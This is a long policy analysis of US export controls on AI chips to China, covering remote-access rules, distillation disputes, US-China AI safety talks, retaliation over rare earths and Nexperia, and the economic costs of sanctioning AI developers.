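The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence mainly by how fast they calculate. It measures a chip's total processing performance by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, which many developers used to train their models in 2023 and 2024, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. Some slower chips also need one if their performance is high for their size, because a manufacturer could otherwise join several small chips into one fast one.

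The United States also restricts China's access to the machines that make chips. The most important are extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only ASML sells. The first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block their export to China, and the Biden administration and its allies extended the restrictions to many other tools. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that without these machines China struggles to make 7-nanometre or better chips at scale. TSMC used a 7-nanometre process for Nvidia's best chip of 2020. Chhabra heads national security policy at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers.

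TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so a control on goods leaving the United States would not cover them. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines. TSMC therefore needs a US licence to make a restricted chip for a Chinese AI developer, even if the chip never enters the United States.

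The Entity List adds restrictions on particular organisations. Suppliers may need a licence to sell them even ordinary US goods that other Chinese companies can buy freely. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has been on the list since 2019, and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, since 2020. BIS added the AI developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military.

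### Tightening, loosening and tightening again

Successive presidents have changed the controls many times, and President Trump has moved them in both directions:

| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for the fastest AI chips and for many chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | BIS redraws the chip thresholds to cover versions that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
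| January 2025 | President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sets up a worldwide licensing system | Tighter on paper; Trump drops it in May |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | It agrees to license the H20 after all | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Trump allows sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
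| October 2026 | The Treasury proposes wider limits on American investment in Chinese AI | Tighter, if adopted |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' use of US chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

The early changes to the rules followed Nvidia's attempts to design around them. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under control. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just below another threshold of 2,400.

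The H200 was a much bigger concession. It calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so its score is nearly seven times that of the H20. Amodei called selling such chips to China "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence.

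Besides restricting hardware, the US government has limited American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI. Biden ordered the limits in 2023, and Congress later wrote such limits into law. According to *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026), draft rules from October 2026 would ban some AI deals that investors currently only have to report to the Treasury. The draft would also extend the programme to biotechnology and to more countries, including Russia and Iran. The public can comment on it until 7 December.

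### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers also rented time in other countries, often in Southeast Asia, on chips they could not import. The chips never entered China, and BIS had written its controls mainly for shipments of hardware. BIS (2026) describes its November rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around the restrictions on shipments.

The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply controlled chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a combined score above 12 million, which KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) equates to about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The Chinese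 developer DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. The threshold is a little over a third of that cluster, and frontier developers now use far larger clusters.

BIS counts data centres that share workloads as a single system, and it includes US chips inside foreign-made servers. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips may also need a licence. Operators of data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China, though American companies operating there are largely exempt. Morrison Foerster, a law firm whose clients include companies affected by such rules,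 thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental deals are open to dispute.

### The aim, and a newer argument for it

Officials justify the controls mostly on national security grounds, including the need to keep advanced AI from the Chinese military. They have also been open about wanting a lead. Shortly before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. Chhabra used almost the same words three years later, and added that the main question for US policy was how to keep China behind for as long as possible.

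US chip controls deny China advanced chips, and China cannot get them lifted by accepting limits on AI development. The Montreal Protocol's import bans, by contrast, did not apply to countries that complied with its terms. When Trump relaxed the controls on Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips, he asked for a share of the sales revenue but did not ask China for any commitment about how it would develop AI.

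Amodei's later plan to slow American AI developers and coordinate with China on safety also calls for "holding the line on export controls". Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, gives the reasoning for combining the two. If AI that builds its own successors is powerful and dangerous enough to justify slowing its development, the United States can accept a slowdown only if China slows down at the same time. Otherwise a Chinese developer could catch up.

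Chip controls could make a domestic limit easier to enforce, because they reduce the fear of a foreign rival that makes a government less willing to penalise its own developers. But a law or a binding agreement would still have to impose that limit, and neither exists. American companies can use a longer lead either to test their models more carefully or to pull further ahead. The controls have been in force for four years, but the only waiting period Amodei could report in November was his own company's 14 days.

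Amodei's company also benefits from the controls even if they never lead to a limit on AI development. In 2025 Chhabra defended the controls before the Senate mainly as a way to preserve American leadership. This doesn't make Amodei's newer argument wrong, but a reader might reasonably trust it more if he also committed to support easing the controls once China accepted verified limits of its own.

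### What Chinese developers have lost

China makes fewer and less capable AI chips than American companies do. Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that the best US-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese-made ones, and that American companies probably produced about 100 times as many. The second figure looks high. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had estimated in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and 100 times that would be 20 million, probably more than American designers sold in 2025. The gap would still be very large if the true multiple were closer to 50.

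Chinese developers have much more compute than domestic production could give them, because they also use foreign chips. They bought many before the controls tightened, imported weaker versions legally, rented others abroad and obtained some through smugglers. The total number smuggled is unknown, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers.

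Chinese executives have complained about the chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who told Reuters that Moonshot, the Beijing laboratory behind the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. KIberblick calculates that in that case Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, would not arrive until mid-2027. It also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing the current flagship, Kimi K3.

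Z.ai is already behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which it had planned to release in November 2026. One of Reuters' sources said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model had fallen behind before the rule could have had much effect, and the same source blamed part of the delay on American companies' defences against copying. Moonshot's delay is a forecast of what would happen if it lost access completely. These reports are therefore better evidence of the laboratories' fears than of the rule's effects so far. The Business Times also reported an early sign of a real effect, which is that data centres in Asia have begun approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand.

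Chinese developers' loss of compute has not caused an equal loss of capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the performance of AI models, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as claiming that Chinese models come out at around the same time as the leading US ones and lead the world in some fields. The ministry has an obvious motive to play down the gap, but the two accounts differ by only months. By contrast, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind".

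Several things could explain why Chinese models are only slightly behind American ones despite a large gap in chips. Chinese engineers have had strong reasons to use their compute efficiently, and they can learn from published research and American models. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers, so comparing total compute exaggerates the difference in training compute. The small gap in models doesn't show that the controls have failed, because Chinese models might have been level or ahead without them. Chhabra makes this point by asking where the competition would stand without the controls, which nobody can answer with much confidence.

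### Two futures for the compute gap

Rhodium Group, a China-focused research firm, estimated how different US policies would change the compute gap by 2030. It measured the gap as the total AI compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, in China or abroad.

In a transactional scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent US chips through large American cloud companies. In an enforcement scenario, the government and Congress restrict remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. Each scenario has one version in which China's own chip production expands slowly and another in which it expands quickly.

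| Rhodium's scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement makes a big difference in 2027, but the result in 2030 depends mostly on Chinese factories. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two scenarios, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its most influential advisers on technology keep changing.

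A rough calculation turns these ratios into time. Suppose that both countries devote the same share of their compute to their largest training run, and that the largest run grows fourfold every year, which is close to the historical rate. The time by which the smaller side trails is then

lag in years = log(gap) ÷ log(4)

Under the formula, a sixfold gap gives a lag of about 1.3 years and a twelvefold gap gives 1.8 years, because each doubling adds six months. The actual lag has been shorter, for the reasons above, so the six months added per doubling may be a more useful figure than the total lag.

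Six months would cover two of the 90-day waits that Amodei recommends, or three 60-day ones, so American developers would use up the time gained from stricter enforcement after two or three new generations of models. Controls could make a short pause or a few waiting periods safer for the country that adopts them. They could protect a slowdown of many years only if the gap kept widening, which in Rhodium's figures happens only if Chinese chip production falls short of expectations.

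### The dispute over self-reliance

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the controls would help China in the long run. Nvidia had a great deal of revenue at stake. According to Rhodium, he and his allies see AI that improves AI as part of ordinary progress, so they don't expect a brief period in which a lead in compute would be decisive. They think tighter controls push China to develop its own chips sooner and give up the chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

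A Chinese AI company that can buy an Nvidia H100 has little reason to struggle with a slower Huawei chip and less mature software. When it loses access to Nvidia's chips, it buys from Huawei instead, which gives Huawei's engineers the money and practical experience they need to improve. Before 2022, many Chinese companies preferred American chips, whatever their government wanted.

But China's government had wanted its own chip industry long before these controls, and set up a large state fund for it in 2014. It also did not welcome American chips when Trump offered them. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and Stan (2026) found in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that licensed chips were still not shipping in September 2026. In November, Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" for the H200 to China's efforts to build up its own chips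 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chhabra argues that Beijing will tolerate other countries' dependence on China but no dependence of its own.

The few orders are good evidence that offering more chips now would not keep China dependent. They are weaker evidence that this was also true in 2022, since the first controls may have convinced Beijing that it could never rely on American suppliers.

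Controls on chips increase demand for Chinese alternatives, while controls on chipmaking tools restrict their supply. Huang's argument is therefore strongest against a policy that blocks chips but allows exports of the tools. If the controls on tools hold, Chinese chipmakers may be unable to meet the demand for domestic chips.

On Rhodium's figures, even if strict enforcement caused all of the fast growth in Chinese production, and production would have grown slowly under the transactional approach, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would also have given the United States a larger lead in the years before. It would leave a smaller gap in 2030 than the alternative only if it sped up Chinese production by even more than Rhodium's optimistic case. Huang's side would have a stronger case if it relied on the years after 2030, when a self-sufficient China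 could ignore American controls altogether, or on the leverage that Chinese dependence would give the United States.

The United States would have more leverage over chips that Chinese developers rent than over chips they buy, because a cloud company can end a rental the same day, while a seller cannot take back an H200 once it is in a Chinese data centre. If the United States wanted to use compute for coercion, it could let Chinese developers rent chips only as long as they accepted safety tests or outside auditors. Beijing would probably be reluctant to let its leading laboratories depend on these rentals, given how few H200s the laboratories have ordered.

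### The threat over copied models

In July 2026 the United States threatened Chinese developers with sanctions over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Distillation can save much of the cost of developing a model from scratch. On 22 July US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Bessent warned of possible sanctions, according to Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026). BIS was already investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had obtained US chips illegally.

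China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and an example of "AI hegemony". It said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it promised to take all necessary measures to protect Chinese firms. There was also opposition inside the United States, where nearly 200 startups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to the open-weight models published by Moonshot and its Chinese rivals. Anyone can download and run these models.

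In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency made more detailed accusations in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. They accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). China's foreign ministry again denied the accusations.

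*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, or issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. Z.ai had been on the list since 2025, but for other reasons. The government later listed Megaspeed over access to chips.

American companies acted instead, without a government order. Anthropic banned majority-Chinese-owned companies from using its models in September 2025. In October 2026 it announced new technical defences, including one that stops users from altering a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. Reuters' sources credit such measures by Anthropic and OpenAI with slowing Chinese development, and Z.ai's delay is the main example.

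The threat seems to have achieved little. No Chinese laboratory publicly promised to stop distilling, and Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Distillation is hard to deter because outsiders struggle to prove it and the savings are large.

### Talks on AI safety

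When Bessent made his threat, the two governments were preparing a dialogue on AI and a visit by President Xi Jinping to Washington. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, warned in the Reuters report that Chinese retaliation could wreck both, depending on how many companies the United States punished and how severely.

The visit went ahead from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed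 up work on military crisis communications.

This is a limited test, because the United States had not carried out its threat. The remote-access rule was a harder test. BIS released it on 15 November, and it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. Even so, the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this.

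The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, also took place while the chip controls were in force. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China does sometimes break off talks in protest, as in July 2024, when it suspended discussions on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. It has apparently not considered chip controls a good enough reason to suspend talks on AI.

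Chip controls and safety talks can proceed together, at least when the talks require few concessions. A hotline would let both governments check whether an alarming incident is an accident, without either giving up any capability. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is also easy to make and hard for the other side to verify. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A country that is behind in AI has more reason to seek coordination than one that is ahead has to accept it.

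A binding limit on frontier AI would be much harder to combine with the controls. If both countries paused while the United States had 12 times as much compute, China would be agreeing to stay behind. China might prefer an equal cap on the size of training runs, but that would cancel much of the advantage the US government has spent four years trying to protect. Relaxing the controls in exchange for verified limits could give both sides a reason to sign an agreement, though the United States would have to decide whether it wanted Chinese restraint more than its lead.

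## What technology controls cost the countries that impose them

When a country imposes technology controls, its companies lose sales, and the target may retaliate by withholding materials, making them scarce or expensive. Customers who turn to other suppliers may never come back, which leaves the sender with less to threaten them with in the next dispute. These losses make up C, the sender's cost, in the comparison q × V > C.

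### Lost sales

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, measured what American suppliers lose when their government restricts sales to their Chinese customers. It matched Chinese organisations that the Commerce Department had added to the Entity List and two similar lists with a database of suppliers and customers, which produced 250 events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 US suppliers.

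Their method, called an event study, compares how a share moved after some news with how it would probably have moved without it:

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

In the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% more than predicted. The prediction was based on how closely each share had followed the wider market, and groups of similar shares (by size, for example), in the months before the news. The average supplier lost $857 million of market value, or about $130 billion in total across 156 suppliers. The shares had not fallen significantly in the ten days before the announcements, so investors do not seem to have expected them.

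The suppliers also shrank. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no customers on the lists. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that the government had not listed, probably because they feared these customers would pass the goods on to listed companies. Over the following three years, they did not replace the lost customers at home or in allied countries.

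The $130 billion is a fall in the value investors put on all future profits, not a yearly cost, so adding the lost revenue to it would count the same damage twice. The revenue and job estimates leave out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most, and this may raise those estimates slightly. The share-price data end in 2022, so they barely cover the chip controls of that October.

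Nvidia had more to lose from those controls than any other company. When the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia said it would take a $5.5 billion charge, and its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading, Fortune (2025) reported. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, for unsold chips and supplies Nvidia had already agreed to buy, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia warns it could miss out on $50bn market opportunity*. Nvidia could not easily sell the H20 outside China.

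In October 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'* puts the earlier share at about 70%. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's China market share fallen to zero* says $17 billion in revenue is at risk.

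US controls caused only part of this loss, because Chinese regulators discouraged purchases after Washington had allowed them again. Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China by late August 2026 (Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to October, more than the September reports of stalled shipments suggested, and then stopped shipping them (Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

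Those sales were about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue that quarter, which was twice its revenue a year earlier. It expects $130 billion in the next quarter without any Chinese data-centre sales. Customers elsewhere have mostly wanted more of its best chips than it could supply, so a chip that could not go to China usually went to someone else. The suppliers in the New York Fed study did not have this excess demand. Withholding AI chips may therefore cost sellers unusually little, at least while the chips are scarce.

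Anthropic voluntarily stopped selling to Chinese-owned customers. Amodei said the ban had cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI*. A month before the ban, Anthropic had announced annualised revenue of over $5 billion, so the loss was probably at least several percent of revenue. Amodei presented the loss as evidence that his support for chip controls was sincere, since the same policy was costing his own company money.

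### Retaliation with metals and magnets

China refines nearly all of the world's gallium, more than half of its germanium and about 90% of its rare earths. Gallium goes into some chips and lasers, and germanium into infrared lenses and optical fibre. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong, compact magnets in electric motors. China has restricted exports of all three during disputes with the United States.

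| Date | What the United States or its allies had done | How China responded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Restricted sales of chipmaking machines | Required licences to export gallium and germanium | Exports resumed at a lower level |
| December 2024 | Added 140 organisations to the Entity List and restricted advanced memory chips | Banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 |
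| April 2025 | Raised tariffs sharply | Required licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | China kept the licences but granted more of them from June |
| October 2025 | Extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries | Announced licences for five more rare earths and for foreign goods containing Chinese ones | Both governments suspended their measures for a year |

China's first restrictions on gallium and germanium exports raised prices more than they reduced output. China exported several tonnes of each metal in July 2023 and none of either in August. By September 2025 germanium cost nearly $5,000 a kilogram outside China, up from just over $1,000 at the start of 2023. Yet in 2024 Nedal Nassar and colleagues at the US Geological Survey modelled how a shortage would spread through the industries that use the metals, and estimated that a total Chinese ban on both would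 reduce US output by only $3.4 billion, about 0.01%. American buyers also got around the later ban on direct sales by importing through other countries.

China's restrictions of April 2025 did more damage. In May it exported about 1,200 tonnes of rare-earth magnets, roughly three-quarters less than a year earlier. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan. The European car-parts makers' association said that several plants and production lines had shut down, and that China had approved only about a quarter of its members' licence applications. Technology controls did not cause this damage, because China was retaliating against tariffs, but it showed what China could do in response to such controls.

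The United States then blocked sales of chip-design software and some aircraft parts to China, and lifted those restrictions in exchange for magnets. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said renewed sales of the H20 chip were part of the same deal, so China had also used magnets to get the chip controls relaxed. A government using chip controls to enforce a limit on AI would be similarly tempted to trade them for something more urgent.

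China's October 2025 export rules resembled the American foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, and the two governments suspended their measures after he met President Xi in South Korea on 30 October. These exchanges help explain why Rhodium Group expects that fear of retaliation will prevent the chip controls from being strictly enforced.

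### Nexperia

The Dutch company Nexperia makes simple chips that often cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. The United States added its Chinese owner, Wingtech, to the Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a listed one, which would have included Nexperia.

The next day the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law that had never been used, which let him block major decisions at Nexperia. He feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive within days. The Dutch government denied acting on American orders, but court documents showed that US officials had told it in June that the chief executive would probably have to be replaced if Nexperia wanted an exemption from the new rule.

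On 4 October China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but sent them to China to be cut into chips and packaged. About 70% of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers could buy similar chips elsewhere, but they needed months to test and approve them.

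Honda stopped production in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and reduced it in the United States and Canada. It later expected the shortage to reduce its operating profit by 150 billion yen (about $1 billion). The parts maker Bosch cut working hours at plants in Salzgitter and Ansbach in Germany and Braga in Portugal. Volkswagen warned that it might have to stop production. Most European carmakers avoided long stoppages by using up their stocks and paying brokers high prices for more chips.

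China began exempting chips for civilian use in early November, after Trump and Xi met, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. This ended the emergency for carmakers but not the dispute. The Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, so the Chinese side found other suppliers. *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026) describes two increasingly separate businesses, one in China and one in Europe.

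The dispute over Nexperia has been costly for both sides. Wingtech's revenue in the first half of 2026 fell 94% from a year earlier, and it lost 406 million yuan ($60 million) (Global Times, *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia*, 2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of setting up a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). In November 2026 the Amsterdam court placed new restrictions on Wingtech, and the officials it had appointed to oversee Nexperia prepared to look for investors (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

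The Nexperia episode shows how a US rule can lead to losses in countries that had no part in making it, although the Dutch order was not an export control and the minister had his own concerns about the chief executive. Nexperia's chips were so cheap that no one could have judged from their price how much damage a shortage would do. An alliance that wants to deny chips to an AI developer would first have to find such weak points in its members' own industries.

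### Customers who turn elsewhere

The Chinese companies in the New York Fed study coped better than their American suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that the Chinese companies kept about as many suppliers as before by replacing American ones with Chinese ones. Non-American companies that already supplied them also earned more, especially those in countries allied with the United States. When a country imposes a control alone, its companies may therefore lose sales to competitors in allied countries as well as in the target country.

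A country that imposes controls also loses leverage when foreign customers leave. The United States could threaten to cut off China's supply of Nvidia chips when Nvidia had most of the Chinese market, but that threat is much weaker if Nvidia's share is close to zero. Customers in other countries may look for alternatives before anyone threatens them, as some did after a US order against Anthropic in June 2026.

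Meanwhile, many American companies now use Chinese AI. In April 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China began investigating the use of Chinese open-weight models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' Republican chairmen reported in November that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

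IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so trade statistics would not show this dependence.

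The committees compare the models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone carriers kept buying despite official warnings. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees warned that removing the models would also take years and cost billions. In the foreword to the committees' report, however, those words describe the earlier technologies, and replacing AI models is estimated to take months. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model it had built into a larger system would take six months.

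Months of work is a moderate burden for one company, but a ban would impose it on thousands at once. Many might not know they had to comply, because a developer can download a Chinese model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product.

Companies adopted these Chinese models because of their low price, not because of US controls. But their popularity means the next sanction would do more harm to the United States, and American startups have already urged Washington not to restrict the models. If a government enforced a limit on American developers by cutting off their leading models, many customers could switch to Chinese models that nobody can withdraw, and the limit would cover less of the AI in use.

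### How much the American economy depends on AI

If the United States sanctioned a leading American AI developer, it could cost the country more than any of these episodes did, because the United States now relies on AI for investment and rising share prices. Estimates of AI's share of economic growth vary even more than the success rates of sanctions.

The highest well-known figure comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama. He found that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it was 4% of the economy. His figure comes from the national accounts, so it includes ordinary office computers and software as well as AI. He also warned that the economy would still have grown without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries might have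 made up about half of the difference.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis included research spending and data-centre construction in AI-related investment, and estimated that it contributed 39% of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Goldman Sachs economists subtracted imports, because a server made in Taiwan adds to American investment but not to American output. They concluded that AI investment had added almost nothing to growth in 2025.

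Goldman's method is the most relevant for estimating the immediate loss of output from a sanction, because if an American company cancels an order for imported servers, most of the lost production is abroad. Furman's figure is a better guide to how much spending would have to shift to other uses.

The stock market is more exposed. In late 2025 JPMorgan estimated that 30 AI-related companies made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. That share includes the parts of Microsoft and Amazon that have little to do with AI. The bank also estimated that these shares had made American households more than $5 trillion richer in a year. It calculated that this had raised consumer spending by about $180 billion a year, based on the usual relationship between wealth and spending.

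These estimates are for 2025, and the boom has since grown. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026. In early 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined total of about $650 billion that year, roughly 2% of US output, mostly in AI.

A rough calculation shows what a heavy sanction might do. Suppose that a government capped the whole industry's training runs and backed the cap with a threat to withhold chips, and that the four companies responded by cutting their investment by a quarter. Suppose also that half of the cancelled spending would have gone on imports. Then

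direct loss = $650 billion × 25% × 50% ≈ $81 billion

which is about 0.3% of US output. If share prices also fell enough to erase the $5 trillion that JPMorgan described, consumer spending would drop by about $180 billion. The total would be about $260 billion in the first year, or 0.8% of output, and most of it would come through the stock market.

The loss could be much larger if investors panicked. Gita Gopinath, formerly second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, calculated in October 2025 that if shares fell as far as they did after the dot-com boom of the 1990s, American households would lose more than $20 trillion and growth would fall by about two percentage points, before counting any drop in investment. Such a crash could also happen without sanctions if AI companies earn less than investors expect.

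Most sanctions a government might consider would do much less damage. If it barred one developer from using cloud computing, rivals would rent the computing power and take many of that developer's customers. A waiting period between models need not stop companies from building data centres, which they also need to serve customers. The economic danger comes mainly from sanctions that convince investors the whole industry will earn less for years.

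Developers benefit from this exposure. The more pension savings and construction jobs depend on them, the less reason they have to expect severe punishment from a government. Carrying out a threat against the industry would do more economic damage now than in 2022, and probably more still in a few years if the boom continues.

### When an accident would cost more

Supporters of strict limits reply that a serious AI accident could cost far more than a recession. Whether this justifies a sanction depends on the size of the accident and on how much the sanction would reduce its probability. Counting only money, a sanction is worth its cost if

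reduction in the chance of an accident > cost of the sanction ÷ cost of the accident

The faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, an example of a modest accident, crashed about 8.5 million computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion. A sanction costing $260 billion would not be worth imposing to prevent one such failure, even if it were certain to work.

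The Covid-19 pandemic is a better comparison for the accidents that most worry supporters of limits, such as a model helping someone make a dangerous virus. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion, about half of it in lost output and the rest in death and ill health. A $260 billion sanction would be justified if it reduced the chance of an accident as costly as the pandemic by 1.6 percentage points. A sanction that caused a crash on Gopinath's scale, and so cost about $600 billion, would have to reduce it by nearly four points. If the accident would kill most people, any noticeable reduction in its chance would justify either cost.

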